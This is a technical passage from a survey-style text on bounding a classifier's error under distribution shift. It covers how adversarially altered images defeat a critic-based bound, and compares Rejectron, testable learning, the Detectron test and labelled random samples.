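The table shows that the critics miss many of the errors the attack causes. The explanation below is inferred from how the bound works. A direct test would compare the logits of altered target images with those of source images.

A critic on the logits takes as input only the model's scores for each class. Suppose the attacker alters a photograph of a cat until its scores are those of an ordinary dog from the source, so the model labels it "dog". The source contains many real dogs with the same scores, and the critic has to label those "dog" too, or its disagreement with the model on the source will rise. Since the critic gives the same output for identical scores, it must also label the altered cat "dog".

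For this to work, the attacker has to keep the altered images from concentrating in one part of logit space. Suppose a model separates cats from dogs without error and gives all images of the same predicted class the same logits. If both domains are half cats and half dogs, the original images occupy only two points in logit space, and each point holds half of the source images.

- If the attacker gives half of the target cats the logits of dogs and half of the target dogs the logits of cats, each point still holds half of the target. Every critic on the logits then has a discrepancy of 0. With 10,000 inputs per domain, the bound is just the sample correction, 0.034. The true error is 0.5.
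- If the attacker instead alters all the cats and none of the dogs, the whole target lands on the dog point. A critic that says "cat" there disagrees with the model on the whole target but only half of the source, for a discrepancy of 0.5. The bound is 0.534 and remains valid.

Both attacks alter half of the target and cause the same number of mistakes. The critic detects the second attack because it makes one kind of logit more common than in the source. With ten or a hundred classes, an attack that pushes each image towards the nearest wrong class often spreads its mistakes over many classes. The objective also favors this spread, because an image no longer helps the attacker once the retrained critic disagrees with the classifier on it.

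In the balanced case, as with perfectly matched features, changing the loss or the kind of critic on the logits would not help. Confidence-based estimates fail for the same reason. Average thresholded confidence (ATC), for example, would predict the source error. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), which introduced ATC, proves that every method of this kind gives inconsistent estimates on some shifts, and an attacker who can manipulate the logits can build such a shift.

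The result resembles the matched features of domain-adversarial training, except that the encoder is fixed and the attacker searches for a target input that the encoder already maps to the wrong part of feature space. For an undefended network, such inputs exist close to almost every image.

### Which assumption fails

Covariate shift still holds after the attack, because the labelling function gives a photograph of a frog the same label after its pixels have moved by at most four brightness levels. The identity $\epsilon_T(h) = \epsilon_S(h) + \Delta(h, y^*)$ therefore still holds for the altered target, so if the bound is too low by more than sampling noise can explain, the critic assumption is false. On CIFAR-10.1 with half the images altered, the source error was at most 0.131, so the measured discrepancy of the true labels was at least 0.226, compared with 0.154 for the critic.

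The assumption can fail because no critic in the class is good enough or because training did not find one that is. On five of the ten informative pairs in the table, the averaging loss failed at 50% and the complement loss did not. Training with the complement loss found a good enough linear critic on the logits for these pairs, so the averaging loss failed because of poor training. Both losses failed on the other five pairs, and the table doesn't show whether a better critic existed.

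Hoeffding's inequality, which gives the sample correction, also requires the held-out inputs to be independent of one another and of the critic. The attack as described does not violate this condition, although an attacker who optimises those same inputs against the critic seems to.

The sequence of critics depends on the source data and the target training images, but not on the held-out images. Given those training images, the attack is a fixed rule that alters each held-out image using only that image, its label and possibly some random noise. Applying the rule separately to independent images leaves them independent. If the attacker alters an exact share of the images, chosen at random, the held-out set is a mixture of altered and unaltered images. Hoeffding's inequality still applies, because it requires the terms to be independent but not identically distributed. The sample correction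 therefore remains correct for a target in which the same rule alters the same share of inputs.

Attackers with more control could break this condition. They might inspect the whole held-out set and alter only the images on which the alteration works best, so that the sample no longer represents any larger stream of inputs. More simply, they could wait until the user has computed the bound before altering any inputs. In the example with a bound of 0.364 and an error of 0.30, an attacker who does this and succeeds on half of the later inputs raises the error to 0.65. This does not contradict the theorem, because its guarantee covers only the distribution that supplied the sample. The deployed model now receives inputs from a different distribution, and no critic trained on the earlier inputs could have detected the change.

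### How far the results reach

Marchant and colleagues ran the attack and computed the bound once for each pair and attack fraction. Because several steps are random, they warn against reading much into any single pair. The totals are more reliable, but the 17 pairs are not independent tests, since they come from nine datasets and four of them share CIFAR-10 as their source.

The significance tests need similar caution. With a one-sided signed-rank test, they compared the discrepancy from their loss with the larger of the other two. The p-value was $3.3 \times 10^{-4}$ without an attack and below $6.0 \times 10^{-10}$ with one. The smallest possible exact p-value for seventeen pairs is $1/2^{17}$, or about $8 \times 10^{-6}$, so the second figure must come from several results per pair, perhaps from different attack fractions or from attacks computed with other losses, and such results are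 not independent.

The tabulated attacks targeted a critic trained with the complement loss, so the bounds from the averaging and uniform losses were tested on alterations designed to fool a different critic. These two losses might do even worse against an attack aimed at them. This makes the lead of the complement loss more credible, and the violation counts for the other two probably underestimate what an informed attacker could achieve.

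The attack was probably not as strong as it could have been, even against the classifier it targeted. On CIFAR-10.1, that classifier still labeled nearly four in ten altered images correctly. Each step had a size of 8/255, twice the largest change allowed. If the steps use only the sign of the gradient, as is standard in attacks of this type, each step moves every pixel to one end of its permitted range, and the attack never tests the values in between. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* notes that researchers use an ensemble of attacks, with no parameters to tune, when robustness itself is the claim. The violation counts here come from a single attack with one set of parameters, so a stronger attack may violate bounds that held in this test.

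All the critics took the logits as input, so the feature bound remains untested. It might hold longer, because an attacker would have to imitate a source image in hundreds of numbers instead of the ten logits of a ten-class model. But it is also much looser, and an attacker can use gradients to steer the features as well as the logits. None of the models had undergone adversarial training in the usual sense, which is training on altered images so that small changes no longer affect the prediction. An attack would raise the true error of such a model less, so the bound would be harder to break.

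The tests also exclude models that adapt to unlabelled target inputs during training. An attacker who controls part of the target data could influence such a model as well as the critic.

### Attacks on related methods

In test-time adaptation, a deployed model keeps adjusting itself to the unlabelled inputs it receives, so altered inputs can affect the model itself. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) reports that, on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, an attacker who controls half of each batch succeeds between 90% and 96% of the time, depending on the adaptation method. With 20% of the batch, the success rate is lower but still averages about 3.6 times that of one earlier attack. A larger share gives the attacker more influence over the batch statistics to which the model adapts.

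The same experiments are relevant to the difference between balanced and one-sided attacks. When the attack optimized only its own loss, it produced pronounced spikes in the distribution of labels, while the full method produced much smaller ones. A critic can detect such spikes without any correct labels, so an attacker who already avoids them for other reasons would also be harder for the critic to catch.

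An attacker can also target confidence scores, which most estimators of target error depend on. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) studies models that answer questions about images, using scores meant to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. An attacker who knows which answers are correct can lower their scores and raise those of wrong answers until the ranking is almost completely reversed. Without that knowledge, the attacker can treat a high initial score as a sign that the answer is correct, and so lower the high scores and raise the low ones. This version could be tested on two kinds of score. In all 24 combinations of model, dataset and score, the chance that a correct answer outranked a wrong one fell to between 0.26 and 0.46, below the 0.5 of random guessing.

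That result weakens the objection that the attack on the critic's bound needs correct labels. An attacker without them could use the model's own predictions on the unaltered images, which are right 91% of the time on CIFAR-10.1.

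## Ways to replace or test the critic assumption

The critic assumption depends on the target sample, so an attacker who chooses the target inputs can make it false without changing a label. An assumption about the labelling function alone avoids this problem, because if $y^*$ belongs to a known class of simple rules, it belongs to that class whatever the inputs are. Algorithms built on such an assumption can withstand such an attacker, but only because they are allowed to abstain. The other options are to test for a harmful shift without bounding the error, or to label some target inputs and count the classifier's mistakes on them.

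### Rejectron

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) studies binary classifiers that face arbitrary target inputs. If a classifier has to answer every time, an attacker who finds one mistake can send the same input over and over. The paper therefore uses a selective classifier, which predicts with a model $h$ on inputs in a set $A$ and abstains on all others.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, takes $n$ labelled source inputs and $n$ unlabelled target inputs.

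1. Choose the model $h$ in $H$ that makes the fewest mistakes on the source sample, and let $A$ contain every input.
2. Search $H$ for the classifier $c$ with the highest score. The score is the share of target inputs that lie in $A$ and on which $c$ disagrees with $h$, minus $n+1$ times their disagreement on the source.
3. If the score is above a tolerance $\varepsilon$, remove from $A$ every input on which $c$ and $h$ differ, and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

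With the weight $n+1$, one disagreement on the source outweighs disagreement on the whole target. Every $c$ that removes inputs therefore agrees with $h$ on the entire source sample. A critic, by contrast, may disagree with $h$ on some of the source in order to disagree more on the target.

Each round removes more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the target sample, so there are at most $1/\varepsilon$ rounds. The search in step 2 is an ordinary training problem. We repeat each source input $n+1$ times with the label $h$ gives it, add each remaining target input once with the opposite label, and look for the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on this data. With 10,000 inputs from each domain, this gives about 100 million training examples.

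### What Rejectron guarantees

Suppose $y^*$ belongs to $H$, $H$ has VC dimension $d$, and every search finds the true optimum. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\Pr_{x\sim T}[h(x)\neq y^*(x),\ x\in A]\leq 2\varepsilon^*, \qquad \Pr_{x\sim S}[x\notin A]\leq \varepsilon^*,$$

$$\varepsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{8d\ln(2n)}{n}}+\frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n},$$

when the tolerance is $\varepsilon^*$.

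The proof of the error guarantee uses $y^*$ as a candidate for $c$. Since $y^*$ is in $H$ and makes no mistakes, $h$ makes none on the source sample either, so the two agree there. The score of $y^*$ is therefore the error of $h$ on the accepted part of the target sample. The algorithm stops only when no candidate scores above the tolerance, so this error is at most $\varepsilon^*$. The factor 2 accounts for generalizing from the sample to new target inputs.

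No $c$ disagrees with $h$ on the source sample, so the algorithm never rejects an input from that sample. A VC argument then bounds the rejection rate on new source inputs, because at most $1/\varepsilon^*$ classifiers from $H$, together with $h$, determine the set $A$.

A second theorem covers an attacker who knows the model, the labelling function, the source sample and the algorithm. The target inputs start out as ordinary source inputs, and the attacker replaces as many as they like. The error on the resulting sample is still at most

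$$\sqrt{\frac{2d\log_2(2n)}{n}}+\frac{\log_2(1/\delta)}{n},$$

and the inputs that the attacker left alone but the algorithm rejects make up no more than this share of the sample. For intervals, which have VC dimension 2, the limit is about 0.076 with 10,000 inputs per domain and $\delta=0.01$. For linear classifiers on 1,600 features, a limit of 0.1 requires about 7.6 million inputs per domain. For a class with VC dimension one million, it requires nearly 7 billion. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that, for some classes, no algorithm can improve on the order of $\sqrt{d/n}$.

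The error guarantee bounds the share of all target inputs that the model both accepts and gets wrong. If the model accepts only 10% of target inputs and this share is 5%, half of its predictions on accepted inputs are wrong.

No theorem can limit the rejection rate on every possible target, since a target may have nothing in common with the source. But if every input is at most $w$ times as common in the target as in the source, the target rejection rate is at most $w$ times the source rejection rate. In the two-region example, $w$ is at most 5, so rejecting 1% of the source means rejecting at most 5% of the target.

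### Rejectron on the threshold example

In the threshold example, with the source on $[0,1]$ and the target on $[2,3]$, let $H$ contain all intervals, including unbounded ones, so that it contains the model and both candidate labellings.

In the first round, the interval from 0.5 to 1.5 agrees with the model on the whole source and disagrees on the whole target. Its score is 1, and Rejectron removes every input above 1.5 from $A$. No target input remains, so the algorithm stops in the next round. It abstains on the whole target and on none of the source. Its target error is 0 under both $g_1$ and $g_0$ because it makes no predictions on the target.

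The critic's bound with intervals was 1 in the same case, which is equally uninformative. The two methods differ when half the target comes from $[0,1]$ and half from $[2,3]$. The critic's bound is then 0.5 for the target as a whole. Rejectron finds the same interval, abstains on the half from $[2,3]$, and predicts the rest without error.

If $H$ contains only increasing thresholds, the source sample fixes the threshold very close to 0.5. Every classifier that matches the source sample then predicts 1 on the whole target, so Rejectron accepts everything. These predictions are all correct under $g_1$ but all wrong under $g_0$, which no threshold can express.

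### The price of assuming that $y^*$ is in the class

Requiring $y^*$ to belong to $H$ is stricter than the ideal critic assumption, which holds whenever $y^*$ is in $H$ and sometimes when it isn't. But an attacker who controls only the inputs cannot violate the stricter requirement.

An attacker who controls the labels can make Rejectron accept inputs that the model gets wrong. In the grid example, where source and target points alternate and every target label is wrong for the model, an interval that avoids all source points contains at most one target point. Rejectron therefore finds a disagreement of 0.001 and accepts everything. A class that contains the attacker's labelling must include unions of 1,000 intervals. Its VC dimension is 2,000, which makes the guarantee vacuous with 10,000 inputs per domain.

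Whether a class contains $y^*$ also depends on the features. After the balanced attack that swaps the logits of cats and dogs, the correct label is no longer a function of the logits, so no class of classifiers on the logits contains $y^*$. Rejectron would accept the whole target, even though half of it is misclassified. A class of networks that take pixels as input might contain $y^*$, but its VC dimension would probably be too large for a useful guarantee.

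Small violations also limit what a method can guarantee. If the best classifier in $H$ has error up to $\eta$ in each domain, Goldwasser and colleagues showed that no method can always keep both the target error and the source rejection rate below $\sqrt{\eta/8}$. For $\eta=0.02$, this bound is 0.05.

They tried a simplified version on handwritten letters. It trains one classifier to separate source from target images and rejects those that clearly look like target images. Half of the adversarial test set was ordinary letters. For the other half, they took one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 near-copies, each with a slight change to a single pixel. The simplified version kept both error and source rejections low. SelectiveNet, a network that can abstain but learns only from source data, had an error rate of 77%, presumably on the near-copies alone. However, thousands of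 near-copies form dense clusters that are easy to detect without labels. An attack whose misclassified images were spread out as evenly as the source images would be a harder test.

### Accepting or rejecting the whole target

Exact search is computationally intractable even for very simple classes. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, looked for efficient algorithms by allowing a learner to reject the whole target sample. If it accepts, it returns a classifier. It must meet two conditions, each with probability at least $1-\delta$:

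- Soundness: if the learner accepts, the classifier's target error is at most $\varepsilon$.
- Completeness: if the target inputs have the same distribution as the source inputs, the learner accepts.

Soundness holds for every target distribution, but it requires $y^*$ to belong to $H$ and the source inputs to follow a known kind of distribution, such as a Gaussian. If no classifier in $H$ is perfect, the guarantee weakens to a constant times the joint error $\lambda$, plus $\varepsilon$. Klivans and colleagues proved that some such dependence on $\lambda$ is unavoidable. Acceptance therefore does not certify that $\lambda$ is small. Completeness allows the learner to reject a harmless shift.

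The general method compares moments, which are averages of products of input coordinates. The learner rejects if the target's moments up to some degree differ from the source's. Otherwise it fits a polynomial $p$ to the source labels and predicts the sign of $p$.

This works for classes whose members lie between two polynomials, $p_{\text{down}}\leq y^*\leq p_{\text{up}}$, with a small average squared gap on the source. With labels $-1$ and $1$, a wrong sign means that $p$ misses the label by at least 1, so

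$$\epsilon_T(\text{sign}(p))\leq \mathbb{E}_T[(p-y^*)^2]\leq 2\,\mathbb{E}_T[(p-p_{\text{down}})^2]+2\,\mathbb{E}_T[(p_{\text{up}}-p_{\text{down}})^2].$$

Both terms on the right are averages of polynomials. When the source and target moments match, these averages are nearly the same on both distributions, and they are small on the source if $p$ fits well. There is therefore no need to search for a disagreeing classifier.

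A second method uses disagreement more directly. The learner uses source data to find $y^*$ precisely enough that only a small region of inputs remains uncertain, and it rejects if too much of the target falls in that region. In our example, the uncertain region for thresholds is a tiny gap around 0.5, so the learner accepts. For intervals, everything to the right of the source is uncertain, so it rejects. The moment test would reject in both cases because the average input has moved from 0.5 to 2.5.

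The running times depend heavily on the class. $d$ is the number of input coordinates, and a halfspace is a linear classifier with two labels.

| Class | Source inputs | Is $y^*$ in the class? | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces through the origin | Log-concave, standardised | Not required | Polynomial in $d/\varepsilon$ |
| All halfspaces | Gaussian | Required | $d^{O(\log(1/\varepsilon))}$ |
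| All halfspaces | Gaussian or uniform on $\{\pm1\}^d$ | Not required | $d^{\tilde O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$ |
| Decision trees of size $s$ | Uniform on $\{\pm1\}^d$ | Not required | $d^{O(\log(s/\varepsilon))}$ |

For convex sets and monotone functions, certifying the target provably takes $2^{\Omega(d)}$ time, while ordinary learning takes about $2^{\sqrt d}$ for a fixed error. In ordinary learning, we can check a classifier on fresh labelled data. We can't do that here because the fresh data would have to come from the target.

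### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later work extends these guarantees to more classes and finds their limits. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) covers regression and includes a polynomial-time algorithm for networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units. Such networks are still much shallower than the image networks in the critic experiments.

*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) improves the algorithms that abstain on single inputs. The method fits a classifier to the source, then looks for a polynomial whose average, weighted by the classifier's predictions, is much larger on the target than on the source. It rejects the inputs responsible for the difference and repeats. For logical formulas that join $s$ AND-clauses with OR, the running time falls from $d^{\tilde O(\sqrt s)}$ to $d^{O(\log^2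 s)}$ when source inputs are uniform on $\{\pm1\}^d$. The method also gives a learner that must accept small shifts, which weakens the objection that a whole-sample test may reject harmless shifts.

Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, showed that efficient learning needs the assumption on source inputs. Without it, any efficient learner that accepts or rejects whole samples can be converted into an efficient one that abstains on single inputs. A learner that rejects a sample has distinguished source from target, at least weakly. The conversion amplifies this signal until it splits the inputs into regions where the learner accepts, regions that are almost all source, and regions that are almost all target, where the new classifier abstains. Learning with abstention on single inputs is known to be hard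 for halfspaces, so learning that accepts or rejects whole samples is hard too. The difficulty disappears if, before seeing the target, the learner can request labels for inputs of its choice.

Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proposed a quantity that is closer to the critic's bound:

$$M(h)=\sup_{f\in H}\big[\epsilon_T(h,f)-\epsilon_S(f)\big], \qquad \epsilon_T(h)\leq M(h)+\lambda.$$

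Here the auxiliary classifier $f$ must match the source labels instead of the model's predictions. The triangle inequality gives $\epsilon_S(h,f)\leq\epsilon_S(h)+\epsilon_S(f)$, so $M(h)$ is never larger than the ideal critic's bound, $\epsilon_S(h)+\max_f\Delta(h,f)$. In the two-region example with two classes and unrestricted classifiers, $M(h)$ is 0.44 and the ideal critic's bound is 0.448.

If $y^*$ is in $H$, then $\lambda=0$ and $M(h)$ is a valid bound by itself. Otherwise, $M(h)$ relies on $\lambda$ more than the critic's bound does. Suppose $H$ contains only the model, with error 0.10 in both domains. The critic's bound equals the true error of 0.10, but $M(h)$ is $-0.10$ and reaches the true error only after the full $\lambda$ of 0.20 is added.

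### The Detectron test

Ginsberg and colleagues adapted Rejectron into the Detectron, a statistical test for harmful shift that works with neural networks and decision trees. It takes $N$ target inputs and proceeds as follows.

1. Train a copy of the deployed model to keep fitting the source labels and to disagree with the model on the $N$ inputs. Stop if its performance on held-out source data drops by more than 5%.
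2. Set aside the inputs on which the copy disagrees, and train another copy on the rest. Train at most five copies.
3. Record the share of the $N$ inputs on which some copy disagreed.
4. Compare this share with the results of 100 earlier runs, each on $N$ fresh source inputs. Raise an alarm if it is higher than in 95% of them.

In the first step, each target input has weight $1/(N+1)$, so all the target inputs together count for less than one source input. This has the same effect as repeating the source inputs in Rejectron, but doesn't require an enormous training set.

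The test needs the comparison runs because a flexible model can learn to disagree on any small set of inputs. After too much training, the copies disagree on nearly all of them, with or without a shift. A variant of the test compares the entropy of the averaged predictions, which measures their uncertainty, instead of the disagreement rate.

Ginsberg and colleagues measured how often the test detected a real shift while raising false alarms 5% of the time:

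| Shift | Target inputs | Disagreement version | Entropy version | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 10 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 50 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Tissue images from other hospitals | 10 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.42 |
| Tissue images from other hospitals | 50 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Heart disease records | 10 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Heart disease records | 50 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

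These figures are from 2022, and the advantage is greatest for very small samples. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) still preferred the Detectron for samples of fewer than 100 inputs.

The loss used to train the copies affects the test as well as the bound. On the five-level version of the heart disease task, replacing the uniform loss with Marchant and colleagues' complement loss raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.821 to 0.908 with 10 target records, and from 0.913 to 0.984 with 20. At 0.908, an unshifted sample still scores higher than a shifted one in about one of every eleven pairs.

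### When the test raises no alarm

The 5% level limits false alarms but not missed shifts. With 10 images from CIFAR-10.1, the disagreement version raised no alarm in 63% of trials, even though the shift lowered accuracy.

In the threshold example, the test's result depends on the class the copies come from, whether or not the model is right. If the copies are thresholds, none can match the source and disagree on the target, so the test raises no alarm even under $g_0$, where the model is always wrong. If they are intervals, they disagree on the whole target, so the test raises an alarm even under $g_1$, where the model is perfect. Ginsberg and colleagues warn that the test can miss harmful shifts when the model comes from too limited a class.

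The absence of an alarm is even weaker evidence if an attacker chose the inputs. If the attacker alters 10% of the traffic, 35% of random samples of ten inputs will contain no altered ones, and the test could raise an alarm on those samples only by chance. Even with larger samples, the attacker can train copies of the model and adjust the inputs until the copies stop disagreeing, just as the attack on the bound retrained the critic. The detection rates above come from natural shifts, so they don't measure how often the test would detect an attack.

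### Labelling a random sample

The simplest replacement for the critic is to draw $m$ target inputs at random, find their correct labels and count the model's mistakes. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\epsilon_T(h)\leq\hat\epsilon_T(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

At $\delta=0.01$, the last term is about 0.107 with 200 labels and 0.048 with 1,000. The bound needs no critic, no hypothesis class and no source data, and it holds even if the labelling differs between domains.

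For CIFAR-10.1, we can compare it to the critic's bound, both with and without the attack on half of the images. In the two columns on the right, we assume that the observed error equals the true error.

| Images altered | True error | Critic, complement loss | 200 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.093 | 0.287 | 0.200 | 0.141 |
| Half | 0.357 | 0.285 | 0.464 | 0.405 |

Without an attack, 200 labels already give a tighter bound than this critic. Under attack, the bounds computed from labels rise with the error and remain valid, unlike the critic's.

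Hoeffding's inequality also gives a loose bound when mistakes are rare. If the model makes no mistakes on 200 labelled inputs, the exact binomial calculation gives an error bound of 0.023 instead of 0.107.

The labelled inputs must be a random sample of the traffic that the bound is meant to cover. In the two-region example, someone who labels only inputs from region A, perhaps because they are easier, measures an error of 2% when the true error is 16%. An attacker must not be able to tell which inputs will be labelled, or they could leave those alone and alter the rest. Labelling mistakes matter less than biased sampling, because if at most 1% of inputs get a wrong label, adding 0.01 to the bound covers them.

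The bound also stops applying when the traffic changes. A user who labels 200 new inputs every week and wants 99% confidence that all 52 bounds in a year hold must use $\delta=0.01/52$, which raises the added term from 0.107 to 0.146.

Labels are sometimes unavailable. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a messaging platform that trains on public messages but may not let anyone read and label the private ones. In other cases, labeling requires an expert, or the correct label only becomes known months later.

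A labelled sample can also test the critic assumption. If the observed error on 1,000 labels exceeds the critic's bound by more than 0.048, the user can reject the bound with 99% confidence. In the attacked case above, the gap is 0.072, so 1,000 labels would usually be enough to detect the failure, while 200 usually would not. Once a target has labels, the direct bound makes the critic unnecessary for that target, but the test is still useful if the user has many similar targets and can label only a few of them.

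### Comparing the four approaches

| Approach | What it assumes | What it costs | Which adversary it withstands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejectron | $y^*$ is in a class of small VC dimension, and the search is exact | Many inputs from both domains, heavy computation, abstention on some or all of the target | One who picks the target inputs with full knowledge of the model, before the algorithm runs |
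| Testable learning | $y^*$ is in or near a simple class, and source inputs follow a known kind of distribution | Possible rejection of the whole target; fast only for some classes | One who picks the target distribution |
| Detectron | Retrained copies of the model can express the harmful disagreement | Up to five training runs per test and 100 comparison runs; gives no bound on error | None with a guarantee |
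| Labelled sample | Random sampling and correct labels | Hundreds of labels, renewed as traffic changes | One who picks labels, representation or inputs before the sample is drawn |

None of the four covers inputs that an attacker changes afterwards. Rejectron can process each new batch from scratch, which protects that batch but delays its predictions until the whole batch has arrived.

The approaches also combine well. A user of a selective classifier can label 200 of the inputs it accepts and use them to bound its error rate on all accepted inputs, which Rejectron's own guarantee doesn't do. The bound holds even if $y^*$ is outside the class.

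An attacker who can't cause undetected mistakes can still exploit abstention by sending a flood of strange inputs. A learner that accepts or rejects whole samples will then reject ordinary users' messages along with the attacker's. Rejectron limits this damage because it rejects few of the inputs that the attacker left alone. A labelled sample always yields an error estimate, but the flood will raise that estimate for everyone unless the user reports error separately for different kinds of input.
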